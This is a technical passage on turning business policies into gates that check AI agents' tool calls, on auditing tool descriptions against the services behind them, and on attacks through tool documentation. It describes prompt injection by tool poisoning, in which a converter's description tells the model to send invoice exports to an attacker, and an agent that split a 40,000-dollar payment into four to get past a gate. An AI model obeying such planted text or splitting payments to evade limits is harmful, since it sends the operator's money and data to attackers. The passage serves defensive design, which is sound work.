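The third step, the static check, finds defects without running the agent:

| Defect | Example | Effect if enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | "Identify the customer first" also blocks the two tools that identify customers | The agent can't do anything |
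| Rule covers tools that only read | Eight airline lookups need the customer's confirmation | The agent asks for permission to check a flight |
| Tool lacks the input | A rule reads an input that its tool doesn't have | The rule blocks every call or none |
| Nothing can satisfy the rule | A rule requires a login where no login tool exists | The tool never works |
| No definite tools | A rule applies to "all tools" and the program can't narrow it down | The rule blocks unrelated calls |

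In the airline compilation, 29 of the model's 79 draft rules had such a defect, as did 7 of 53 in the shop compilation. Most of the others were duplicates from the five runs, and removing them left 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function. A much larger model also produced some of these defects. The checks examine most defects one rule at a time, so two rules will both pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

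The main concern when importing tools is a rule that reads an input missing from the call. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a rule that read `recipient` was applied to an email tool whose input is called `recipients`, so it never blocked anything. The invoicing tools could have the same problem, because Docker's importer renames `amount_cents` to `body_amount_cents`. A refund rule that read the old name would get no amount from any call and might let every refund through.

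#### Rules that work but are wrong

A rule can pass the static check and still contradict the policy it came from. A telecom company's policy included the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests when a bill is overdue, when it should have forbidden them unless the bill is overdue.

NOMOS can catch such errors by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. In runs where the agent had completed its task, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, but it would have refused none of those 44 calls, so the operator could keep that half of the rule. Replay needs suitable recordings, and one airline tool never appeared in a successful run.

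While the agent is working, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the model writes that the customer has agreed, the gate ignores it. Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the retry because the second booking might have differed from the one the customer had approved.

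#### Results and failures

To avoid grading the gate with its own rules, Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline and 11 shop rules:

| Measure | Airline: no gate / gate | Shop: no gate / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% / 2.6% | 30.8% / 6.9% |
| Data-changing calls that got through | 353 / 116 | 611 / 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% / 47.6% | 52.4% / 50.2% |
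| Tasks completed without breaking a rule | 32.4% / 47.6% | 41.0% / 47.8% |

With the gate, the shop agent wasn't noticeably less active, but the airline agent made only a third as many changes. The airline agent still completed at least as many tasks, because a forbidden change usually makes an airline task fail. The differences in the "tasks completed" row could be due to chance, but those in the last row are too large for that.

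The remaining violations mostly come from rules the compiler missed. The model found rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's policy. Of the 40 violations that got through, 21 concern two clauses for which the gate had no rule. One of those clauses restricts where refunds may go. Nothing alerts the operator to such a gap unless somebody compares the finished rules with the policy clause by clause.

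Some rules also block too much. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows an upgrade to a better cabin. The same tool handles both changes, and the compiled rule blocks upgrades too. The hand-written set contained the same mistake, so the wrong refusals counted as correct. The researchers found them only by comparing the policy with another model's objections to the gate's refusals.

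A correct rule can also block ordinary work. For an office chat system, the team wrote a policy that let the agent act only on people, channels and links the user had named. This stopped all the attacks in the test, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent, because many tasks involve a link or channel that the agent finds by reading messages. An invoicing agent would have similar trouble if the clerk asked it to refund "the customer who complained yesterday" and the gate required an invoice number from the clerk.

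The program isn't public, so other researchers can inspect the finished rules but can't reproduce the compiler. Having to write the conditions by hand may also limit its use. If nobody has written a condition for "a manager approved this refund", NOMOS can't express the 500-euro rule.

### Compiled code or a model as the checker

ToolGuard, a system by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), has a model write code instead of using the fixed list of conditions. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the model reads the policy and writes a guard function for each tool, along with examples of calls that comply with the policy or violate it. ToolGuard turns these examples into tests and regenerates each guard until it passes them. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests scores the finished guards, which then check calls without using a model.

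A guard function written in code can do more than a list of prepared conditions allows, such as adding up several refunds. However, the model that writes the guard also supplies the examples behind the tests. If it treats "above 500 euros" as "500 euros or more", it will probably make the same mistake in both, and the guard will pass the tests. Yu and colleagues did not compare ToolGuard with NOMOS under the same conditions.

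Other designs keep a model in the checking loop. PolicyGuard turns a policy into checklists, and a model then reads the whole conversation before every call that changes data. (Progent, another system, has a model write new permissions for each task.) Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and ran it on the airline tasks:

| | NOMOS gate | Model as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls in 250 runs | 0 | 347 |
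| Average time per run | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 47.6% | 47.2% |

The model checker made each run 74 percent longer without measurably increasing the number of completed tasks. It also depends on a good model. When a small local model did the checking, the agent completed only 16 percent of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32 percent for the gate.

A model can judge matters nobody has reduced to data, such as whether a customer's reason for cancelling counts as illness. It is a poor choice for arithmetic and dates, including simple checks such as whether 499.99 euros is above 500. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of calls, and it disagreed with their hand-written rules on 77 of them. In 30 of these cases the model was wrong about facts in the records. For example, it judged four bookings made 23 hours earlier to be outside a 24-hour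 window. The hand-written rules were clearly at fault in three cases, and most of the others were disagreements about how to read the policy.

### Searching the rules for gaps

Even a person who reads every rule can miss a combination of circumstances that no rule covers. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looks for such combinations with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that there are none.

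In ActGov, a model drafts the rules from three sources. The tool specifications show what each tool can do and how risky it is. Records of harmless tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks reveal missing ones. ActGov describes every proposed call by a fixed list of facts, each with a few possible values, such as whether an input came from the user or from an untrusted document. People also write down assertions, which are statements that must hold in every case. The solver then looks for a set of facts *r* and a verdict *v* such that

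Possible(r) ∧ Rules(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

The solver looks for a possible situation where the rules give a verdict that an assertion forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If it proves there is none, an administrator reviews the rules before they go into use. The solver isn't needed after that, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

For refunds, the facts could be:

| Fact | Possible values |
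|---|---|
| Amount in the call | none, up to 500 euros, above 500 euros |
| `full=true` | yes, no |
| Invoice total | up to 500 euros, above 500 euros |
| Manager's approval | yes, no |

The assertion is that no refund above 500 euros goes through without approval. Suppose the draft rule checks only the amount in the call. The solver would find that the rule allows an unapproved call with `full=true`, no amount and an invoice total above 500 euros. A careful person could check all 24 combinations in this list, but 20 yes-or-no facts would produce over a million.

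Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the list of facts and the assertions. The solver can't detect that an agent could split 600 euros into two refunds, because the table doesn't cover earlier refunds. It also can't detect a missing assertion.

The checks also depend on accurate facts. ActGov computes some facts directly, but a model has to read text to determine others, such as where an input came from. If the model gets this wrong, the gate applies a correct rule to a false fact. ActGov also assumes that the tool specifications are trustworthy and that no call can bypass the gate. The first assumption is strong for imported tools. If the documentation presents `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` as read-only but the call emails the customer, the solver can prove that the agent never contacts customers without permission even when it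 does.

### Rules that compile and block nothing

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, studied translation errors on their own, without an agent. They gave a Claude model 372 sentences about who may do what and asked it to translate each into Rego, the rule language of a widely used checker called Open Policy Agent. They compared a single prompt per sentence with a system that works in several steps. Both produced code for 77 of the sentences, and the errors in these were:

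| Error | Single prompt | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule for a sentence that forbids something | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 |
| Missing condition on ownership, such as "their own records" | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Missing condition on status, such as "pending" | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The samples are tiny, so the true error rates could be quite different. The kinds of error are still useful to know because a compiler doesn't catch any of them.

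Suppose the wholesaler's rule is that temporary staff must not delete customers. A faulty translation might be:

```rego
package billing

default allow := false
```

This is valid Rego and looks strict. But it contains nothing about temporary staff or customers. If the gate asks Open Policy Agent whether `deny` holds, the answer is "undefined", because the file has no such rule. A gate that treats this as "no objection" lets the deletion through. A gate that asks about `allow` fares better at first, since the answer is false. Once somebody adds a rule that allows all staff to delete customers, temporary staff can do so too. A correct translation names the forbidden case:

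```rego
package billing

deny if {
    input.subject.role == "temporary"
    input.action == "delete"
    input.resource.type == "customer"
}
```

The gate must also give `deny` priority over `allow`. A single test in which a temporary employee tries to delete a customer would reveal the fault in the first version, if the test runs the same query as the gate.

Missing conditions can also make a rule too permissive. If the translation drops "their own" from "clerks may refund their own invoices", clerks may refund any invoice. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy fixed this with ordinary code that sends the rule back to the model if the sentence contains a phrase like "their own" but the rule doesn't compare the owner with the user. The same kind of check would work for amounts, since a program can easily confirm that the number 500 in the sentence has a counterpart in the rule.

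The multi-step system produced code that passed all automatic tests for 50.3 percent of the 372 sentences, compared with 15.3 percent for the single prompt. Most of the rest got no code. The system derives its tests from its own reading of each sentence, so passing them doesn't prove that the code matches the sentence's meaning. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this and plan to generate the tests separately.

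Experts can also drop conditions when they turn a written policy into a rule. The shop policy in Kamath and colleagues' example allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but the published rule only tests whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool may do so.

In AgentSpec's evaluation, about 96 percent of the rules a model generated for robot-like agents were correct, but they covered only 71 percent of the rules it should have found, according to Yu and colleagues.

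### The 500-euro rule in code

The guide includes the rule "Refunds above 500 euros require a manager's approval." A gate needs three facts to apply this rule, and the call isn't guaranteed to contain any of them.

The first is the amount in cents. If the call contains `amount_cents`, the gate can read the amount directly. If it contains `full=true`, the gate has to find the invoice in the list from `GET /invoices` and use its total.

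The second is the currency. The refund operation has no input for it, so 50000 could mean 500 euros or 500 Swiss francs. The invoice presumably shows the currency, although the documentation doesn't specify this.

The third is proof of approval. The approval has to come from a system in which only managers can create one, and it should name the invoice and the amount. A statement by the model isn't proof, and in this case neither is a message from the clerk, because the rule is meant to limit what clerks can do on their own. NOMOS accepts the user's messages as facts, which is fine when users confirm their own bookings but would be wrong here.

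Assuming that an earlier check has confirmed that any amount is a whole number above zero, the rule becomes:

```python
LIMIT = 50000   # 500 euros in cents

def check_refund(args, invoices, approvals):
    has_amount = "amount_cents" in args
    is_full = args.get("full") is True
    if has_amount == is_full:          # both or neither
        return refuse("send either amount_cents or full=true")

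    invoice = invoices.get(args["id"])
    if invoice is None or invoice.currency != "EUR":
        return hold("cannot compare this refund with the limit")

    cents = args["amount_cents"] if has_amount else invoice.total_cents
    if cents <= LIMIT:
        return allow()

    if approvals.use_once(invoice=args["id"], cents=cents):
        return allow()
    return hold("needs a manager's approval")
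```

The function `use_once` looks for an unused approval for this invoice and amount and marks it as used. If the service then times out, the agent needs a new approval to retry the refund. This is a nuisance, but the first attempt may have gone through.

Without any approval on file, the check gives these results:

| Refund | Cents compared | Result | Does the written rule decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
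| 499.99 euros | 49999 | Allowed | Yes |
| 500.00 euros | 50000 | Allowed | Yes, since 500 is not above 500 |
| 500.01 euros | 50001 | Held | Yes |
| `full=true`, invoice of 600 euros | 60000 | Held | Yes, if the service pays back the total |
| `full=true`, invoice of 600 euros with 200 already refunded | 60000 | Held | No |
| 300 euros, then another 300 on the same invoice | 30000 each time | Both allowed | No |

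The first three cases each catch a different error. If the limit is 500 instead of 50000 because somebody forgot to convert euros to cents, the gate holds the refund of 499.99 euros. If the code has `<` instead of `<=`, only the refund of exactly 500 euros reveals the mistake. If the limit has an extra zero, the refund of 500.01 euros goes through. A fourth test should use a real approval twice, to check that the gate allows the refund the first time and holds it the second.

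The fifth case depends on how the service handles a full refund when 200 euros have already been refunded. It might pay the remaining 400 euros, which needs no approval, or the whole 600. The documents don't specify which, so the check assumes 600, and at worst a manager gets an unnecessary question.

In the sixth case, the guide's wording is ambiguous. Each refund of 300 euros is below the limit, and the natural reading is that the limit applies to each refund. But if the rule is there to stop clerks from giving away large sums, splitting the amount defeats it. If the gate holds a refund of 600 euros, a model trying to finish its task could well attempt two smaller ones without any bad intent.

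Yu and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated bank. Their gate allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. After reading planted instructions, an agent running on Llama 3.3 sent 40,000 dollars to such a payee in four payments of 10,000. The gate allowed each one because it checked who received the money but not the total they received.

To count both refunds together, the gate would have to compare the limit with the sum of all refunds on the invoice. The invoicing API has no operation that lists refunds, so the gate would need its own log, which would miss refunds that clerks make by hand. The gate would also have to record each refund before sending it, or it could check two simultaneous calls against the same total of zero. Someone would still have to decide whether to total refunds by invoice, customer or day.

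Deciding how to read an ambiguous rule can matter as much as the choice of technology. The airline's policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but it's unclear whether one "yes" covers several changes that the agent has announced together. The agent without a gate broke the rules in 36.8 percent of its data-changing calls if one "yes" is enough, and in 66.3 percent if each change needs its own. No compiler can find the right answer in the text, so the importer should list the undecided cases and ask the person responsible for refunds. Until that person replies, the gate can hold the second refund of 300 euros, which takes a minute of a manager's time.

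## Checking imported tools against the real service

The check for the 500-euro rule treats `full=true` as a refund of the invoice total. Suppose the service also refunds any late fees. On an invoice of 480 euros with 40 euros in fees, the check compares 480 with the limit and allows the call, but the service pays out 520. The check correctly follows the documentation, which is wrong about what a full refund includes.

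Documentation is often wrong even when nobody means to deceive. It can be out of date, as when the vendor added the late fees in March but last revised the guide in January. It can be incomplete, as when the entry for the reminder operation doesn't mention the email. Some descriptions are too vague to be true or false ("Process an invoice"), and others describe features that the developers planned but never built. Unlike a wrong server address, these errors don't show up on the first call, because the call succeeds.

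### Descriptions with gaps

A reader can find many flaws in tool descriptions without looking at any code. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, 23 of them official. Three small models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points: the tool's purpose, advice on when to use it, its limitations, its inputs, the length of the text and examples. An average below 3 on any point counted as a flaw. By this standard, 97.1 percent of the descriptions had at least one flaw, and 56 percent didn't make the tool's purpose clear.

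The 97.1 percent figure is high partly because the standard is strict. A description can fail just for lacking a good example, yet agents did not do measurably worse when the researchers removed the examples from their own improved descriptions. The 56 percent figure is more worrying, because a model has little other information to use when it chooses a tool.

Small gaps can also lead a model to retrieve far more data than it needs. The description of one tool for historical share prices mentions "start and end" as an alternative to the input `period`, but the tool doesn't define either as an input or give a date format. A model asked about a single month may therefore use `period` and download several years of prices.

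This kind of scoring can't detect a false description, because the models are given only the description and the input schema. The description "Get the reminder for an invoice" would probably get an adequate score for purpose, even though the call emails the customer. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) bases its standard on comparisons between descriptions and code, and lists accuracy as a separate requirement alongside functionality, completeness and conciseness.

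### When the description and the code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked for false descriptions in 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. (This is not the team behind τ^τ-Bench.) They treat a tool T as a pair of a description, which includes the name and input schema, and the code that runs. Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or outgoing data. Each has a claimed version, from the description, and an actual version, from the code. The tool is inconsistent under this condition:

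DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

In words, either the tool's function differs from the described one, or the tool has an effect that the description leaves out. The second condition covers only omitted effects, so a description that lists an email the tool never sends does not count as hiding an effect. This suits safety, because an unnecessary warning leads to at most an extra confirmation.

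The researchers distinguish seven types of inconsistency, four of function and three of undeclared effects. The examples here are invented:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code does more than described | "List invoices" also searches a partner company's invoices |
| Overclaimed function | The code does less than described | "Search current and archived invoices" skips the archive |
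| Misclaimed function | The code does something else | "Get the reminder" sends it |
| Ambiguous function | The text is too vague to pin down | "Process an invoice" |
| Resource overconsumption | Heavy use of storage or computing goes unmentioned | "Get one invoice" first downloads all of them |
| State mutation | A lasting change goes unmentioned | "List invoices" marks them all as read |
| Data leakage | An outgoing flow of sensitive data goes unmentioned | "Convert an invoice to text" uploads it to another company |

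Overclaimed functions were the most common type, with 35.4 percent of the cases. Undeclared effects made up 24.8 percent.

One of the overclaiming tools submits orders to an exchange called MAX. Its description mentions a confirmation prompt that "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code contains no such prompt and submits the order immediately. Perhaps the author expected the host to ask for approval. An importer would still record the approval as "stated", with a correct quotation, and the operator might conclude that the tool doesn't need a gate. A false claim of a safeguard can therefore do more harm than no claim, which would at least leave the operator unsure whether a safeguard exists.

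Some mismatches are easier to notice than others. An agent that calls a weather tool and gets exchange rates has failed at its task, but it can tell that something is wrong. It can't tell from the output that a tool for "local" PDF conversion uploads each file to an outside service, because the converted text comes back as expected.

#### Two opposite questions

The team's program, DCIChecker, first collects the relevant code. It finds each tool's starting function, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and lists calls that use the network, files or stored secrets.

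It then gives the description and the code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent. The questions are logically equivalent, but models tend to go along with a question's framing. If both answers have the same label, including the type of any inconsistency, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, a third prompt shows the model both explanations and asks it to decide from the code.

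On 400 tools that people had checked by hand, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only whether they are consistent | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Asking only whether they are inconsistent | 78.8% | 100% |
| Asking both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The two answers differed in 38 percent of the cases. An importer could use the same method on text alone by asking a model both whether a tool description agrees with the vendor's manual and whether it contradicts the manual.

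#### How many inconsistent tools the program misses

Of the 19,200 tools in the study, 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker audited the other 17,030 and flagged 1,907, or 11.2 percent. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers, or 35 percent of servers. The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools account for 60 percent of the cases, so an operator who finds a few false descriptions in one tool collection should expect more.

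These counts depend on DCIChecker's accuracy, and the recall of 97.5 percent is misleading here. The 400 hand-checked tools were a random 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and a random 200 that it hadn't. People found 8 errors in the flagged group and 5 in the unflagged group. The precision carries over to the full set, because it concerns only flagged tools. The recall doesn't, because flagged tools make up half of the sample but only 11 percent of the full set:

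| | Sample | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tools | 200 | 1,907 |
| Really inconsistent | 192 | about 1,831 |
| Unflagged tools | 200 | 15,123 |
| Inconsistent but missed | 5 | about 378 |
| Recall | 192 / 197 = 97.5% | 1,831 / 2,209 = about 83% |

The 83 percent recall is a rough estimate from the study's published counts, not a result the study reports. With 5 errors in 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.8 to 5.7 percent, which means roughly 120 to 870 missed tools and a recall between 68 and 94 percent. The central estimate implies that about 13 percent of tools are inconsistent.

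The sample also favors DCIChecker in the comparison with other programs, since 192 of its 197 inconsistent tools are there because DCIChecker flagged them. Of the 197, an earlier program, MCPDiff, found 90, and the general code scanner Semgrep found 5. The fairer comparison uses 280 artificial cases, of which DCIChecker found 263 and MCPDiff 112.

DCIChecker would be of little use for an imported web API, because the code that emails the customer runs on the vendor's computers. Many of the MCP servers in the study probably wrap web APIs too, so DCIChecker's count would miss some of their undeclared effects.

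### Testing a service whose code is hidden

Without the code, an operator can still test the service by sending requests. The easiest test is to compare the responses with the documented format. If the guide shows a refund response with `amount_cents: 12500` and the service returns `amount: "125.00"`, the guide is out of date, and somebody should check the units in every rule that involves money. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), a study of 407 faults that developers had reported on GitHub, recommends this kind of response check, among other measures.

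Most other tests need a test account, with invented customers whose email addresses belong to the operator. The list of questions that the documents leave open is a good place to start:

| Question | Trial call | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| What if a refund has neither `amount_cents` nor `full`? | Send only the `id` | An error, or a refund of the whole invoice |
| Does a repeated call pay twice? | Send the same 10-euro refund twice | One payment or two |
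| What does `full=true` pay after a partial refund? | Refund 200 of 600 euros, then send `full=true` | 400 euros, 600 euros or an error |
| Does `full=true` include late fees? | Refund an invoice with fees | The total with or without them |
| Does the service accept negative amounts? | Send `amount_cents=-500` | An error, or a charge to the customer |

Calls that should fail are as informative as calls that should work. When Hasan and colleagues gathered material for better descriptions, for each tool they ran at least one task that should succeed and one that should produce an error or an empty response. A request for one share's prices on a single day came back empty because the tool needs a range of dates, a limit that a successful request for a whole month would not have revealed.

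Each invalid call should differ from a working call in only one way. If a refund call has a negative amount, a misspelt input and a missing `id`, an error doesn't show which of the three caused it. Invalid calls should also be run in the test account, since the service may accept them. If it does, any safety constraint against the call still applies.

#### Comparing the account before and after

A response contains only what the service chooses to return. The reminder operation might answer with `{"status": "ok"}` whether it looked something up or sent an email. To see the difference, a test program can record the state of the account, make the call, and record the state again:

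```python
def observe(call):
    start = snapshot()
    wait(minutes=10)
    before = snapshot()
    response = call()
    wait(minutes=10)
    after = snapshot()
    background = changes(start, before)
    return response, changes(before, after) - background
```

A snapshot contains all invoices and customers, the account balance, the test mailbox and whatever has arrived at the export address. The program does nothing for the first ten minutes, so any changes in that time, such as a new login time or a daily interest charge, happen by themselves. Apart from these, the reminder operation produces only one change, a new email.

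The snapshot shouldn't rely on the API alone. If `GET /invoices` marks invoices as read, taking the snapshot changes the account. If it returns out-of-date data, the comparison will miss real changes. The mailbox and the bank statement are better evidence because they don't depend on the vendor's documentation.

The importer can then add a fourth status, "observed", to those it already uses for claims:

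```json
{
  "operation": "GET /invoices/{id}/remind",
  "claim": "Sends an email to the customer",
  "status": "observed",
  "evidence": {
    "account": "test",
    "call": "GET /invoices/17/remind",
    "change": "one new message in the test mailbox"
  }
}
```

One such observation is enough to remove a read-only label. But failing to observe a side effect doesn't show that a tool is read-only, so a trial without an email should not cancel a warning in the guide.

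#### Effects that the tests miss

The operator cannot observe some of a tool's effects. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the requested city in the user's profile and reports the request to an analytics service. The forecast is correct, and nothing visible changes. If the code runs on the vendor's computers, only the vendor can disclose these effects.

Other effects happen too late for the comparison to detect. If the invoicing service collects reminders and sends them at midnight, a comparison after ten minutes will show no change. Test accounts can also behave differently from real ones. A vendor may well switch off outgoing email in test accounts to protect its customers, which would make the reminder operation look read-only. A hostile service could exploit this difference.

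Rare effects are hard to find by repeating calls. If an effect occurs at random in a fraction p of calls, the probability of seeing none in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5 percent and n = 60, that is about 4.6 percent, so 60 calls without the effect don't rule out that it occurs in nearly one call in twenty. Real triggers are seldom random, which makes repetition even less reliable. If the service notifies the tax office of refunds above 10,000 euros, 10-euro refunds will never trigger the notification, however many are made.

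#### Why destructive operations need a sandbox

Somebody has to delete a customer to find out what `DELETE /customers/{id}` removes. The service might also delete the customer's invoices, keep them without the customer's name, or reject the request while any are unpaid. In a test account, the operator can create a customer with one paid and one open invoice, delete the customer, and check what happened to the invoices. The same experiment on real data could destroy records the wholesaler has to keep for its taxes.

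A test account is not enough if calls made from it can affect anything outside it. `POST /exports` sends data to any address in the call, and a reminder goes to whatever address the customer record contains. A sandbox should therefore contain only invented data and addresses that the operator controls, and its key should not work on the real account. If the tool comes with downloaded code, that code should run on a separate machine without access to other files or keys.

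Simulations such as Gecko are useful for testing the agent, but a simulation that follows the documentation will repeat its errors, so it can't replace a test account. If the vendor doesn't offer one, the wholesaler can make a few supervised, low-stakes calls to the real service, such as refunding one cent on an invoice it has issued to itself. Some operations can't be tried harmlessly, and their effects should keep the status "unknown".

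### Testing whether an agent can use the tool

A tool can work perfectly in trial calls and still confuse a model. Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, present a system from IBM that tests the tool and the model together. (REST is the usual style of web API.) It proceeds as follows:

1. A program turns each operation in an OpenAPI file into a tool.
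2. A model writes test inputs for the operation: only the required ones, all of them, or a selection.
3. Another model turns each set of inputs into a request in ordinary language.
4. The system sends the inputs directly to the service and stores the response as the correct answer.
5. An agent receives the request, along with the tool and a set of similar ones, and the system compares its call and result with the stored ones.

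The test covered 88 operations from three business services. An agent using Mistral Large made no errors on 53 percent of 629 requests, and one using Llama 3.1 made none on 35 percent. Most errors were wrong types or values, such as the text `'100'` where the service required a number. Both models are old, and current ones should make fewer mistakes of this kind.

In 134 tests on a help-desk service, adding a sample input to each description raised the share of tests without errors from 11 to 76 percent. Agents correctly handled 92 percent of stilted requests, which mostly listed the inputs one by one, but only 65 percent of the most natural ones. An operator who tests with stilted requests will therefore overestimate how well the agent handles a clerk's requests.

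This design can't reveal an undocumented effect, because the correct answer comes from the same service. For the reminder operation, the direct call and the agent's call each email the customer a reminder and return "ok", so the results match and the tool passes.

### Rewriting documentation from trial use

The results of trial calls can also go back into the tool descriptions. DRAFT, the system in *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), does this in a loop with three roles, all played by a language model. An explorer invents a request for the tool and makes the call. An analyser compares the response with the current description and suggests changes. A rewriter makes them and proposes what to try next. If a new request is too similar to an earlier one, the explorer has to think of another, so that the trials cover more of the tool's behaviour. (*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026)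 lists a similar method, Play2Prompt.)

The loop ends after five rounds, or earlier if the description has stopped changing much. DRAFT measures this with

Δ = (sim(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) + BLEU(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)) / 2

where tᵢ is the description after round i, sim measures similarity of meaning and BLEU counts shared sequences of words. The loop stops when Δ exceeds 0.75. Stopping early is worthwhile, since too many rounds made the results worse, perhaps because the descriptions filled up with redundant detail. But Δ compares the description only with its own previous version, so the loop can settle on a false sentence as easily as on a true one.

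With DRAFT's rewritten descriptions, GPT-4o found the correct sequence of calls for 88 percent of tasks on a film database, compared with 71 percent for a standard agent using the original descriptions. On Spotify, the share rose from 28 to 70 percent, but a more thorough search strategy reached 65 percent with the original descriptions, so the rewriting may explain little of that gain. Three doctoral students also compared 50 pairs of old and new descriptions. They judged the new one more accurate in 30 percent of the pairs from one collection and 56 percent from the other, and never judged the old one more accurate.

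These improvements are limited to what a response can show. Given a reminder call that returns "ok", the rewriter might well produce "Retrieves the reminder status of an invoice", which is clearer than the original but still false. An importer could reduce this risk by giving the analyser the before-and-after comparison along with the response. The "correct sequence" measure is also limited, because it counts a task as correct if the right calls appear in the right order, even with other calls in between. An agent that refunded the correct invoice and also deleted the customer would be counted as correct.

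*DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DocsChisel, which changes the kinds of information a tool description contains. The researchers first examined 24,955 tools from 14 collections and identified 17 kinds of information, such as input types, default values and usage examples. Only the name and the description of the tool's function appeared in every collection, and conditions and restrictions on calls appeared in just two.

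They then added or removed one kind at a time. Adding the restrictions helped GPT-4o in all three reported areas of office work, by 0.75 to 11.25 percentage points. Most other effects depended on the model. For instance, removing the labels for optional inputs hurt GPT-4o but helped Claude Haiku 4.5.

DocsChisel therefore adapts the documentation to a particular agent. It runs the agent on sample tasks, has a model analyze the failures and revise the documentation, and repeats the process. It then keeps the version with the highest success rate on a separate set of tasks. This took about 13 minutes per tool and nearly doubled success rates compared with the original documentation.

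When Hasan and colleagues expanded tool descriptions on all points, the success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents needed 67 percent more steps, and results got worse in one case in six.

#### Higher success is not greater accuracy

All these systems judge a description mainly by how well agents perform with it, which can conflict with safety. Suppose the wholesaler gives DocsChisel a set of sample tasks, one of which is to refund 600 euros, and counts that task as complete when the money has been sent. If the description includes the approval rule, the agent stops to ask for a manager's approval and fails the task, but it succeeds if the rule is removed. A program that is allowed to remove "distracting" information and keeps the most successful version is therefore likely to drop the rule.

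A false description of an effect can go undetected in the same way. If every sample task involving `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` is to send a reminder, a summary that omits the word "email" may perform very well.

Better sample tasks help, especially ones where the agent should stop and ask. Keeping safety constraints and observed effects in the importer's records, where the rewriting program can't change them, is safer still. The gate reads its rules from those records, and a simple test can reject any new description that no longer mentions the manager's approval or the email.

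## Attacks through the documentation

The documentation errors described so far are honest mistakes, but an attacker can introduce the same kinds of errors on purpose, and will probably choose ones that trial calls don't reveal. An attacker can also add instructions unrelated to the API, which a model may follow when it reads the documentation.

### Who writes the documents and who reads them

The vendor publishes the official documents, but a stranger can upload a specification to a public collection under the vendor's name. Someone who breaks into the vendor's website can edit the official guide. If an importer uses forum posts or recorded calls, anyone who can post an answer or get a call into the log also has some influence on its output.

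Some attackers want money, data or the operator's login key, and others want to run programs on the operator's computer. A company that charges per call may only want agents to choose its tool over a competitor's.

These attacks don't require access to the operator's systems. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls a tool's description, input schema and responses, but can't change the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the agent's software or the model. Such an attacker only has to publish a tool and wait for somebody to install it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites community reports of poisoned tool descriptions in two public registries, Smithery and Glama.

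The harm depends on who or what reads the text:

| Reader | What a hostile document can cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It outputs a harmful call | An export goes to the attacker's address |
| Importer | It runs code or sends requests for the attacker | The login key goes to the attacker's server |
| Constraint extractor | It records a false rule or misses a real one | The host runs exports without asking anyone |
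| Human reviewer | The person approves a different text from the one the model receives | Hidden instructions get into the tool library |

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by which component can stop each one earliest and which can still limit the damage. It finds that most existing defences protect individual tools, while the host, the network connection and the registries have less protection.

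### The model: tool poisoning

Suppose the wholesaler adds a free currency converter from a public collection to its invoicing tools. The converter's documentation describes the conversion but also includes an instruction to send exports to an address the attacker chose. The host sends all tool definitions with every request, so the model receives this instruction even when the clerk asks it to export the March invoices to the company's accountant, which doesn't require the converter. If the model follows the instruction, it sends the invoices to the attacker's address.

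The converter never runs. The harmful call uses `POST /exports`, a tool the wholesaler trusts, so sandboxing the converter or blocking its network access wouldn't help. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this shadowing and lists it among 31 attacks on MCP agents.

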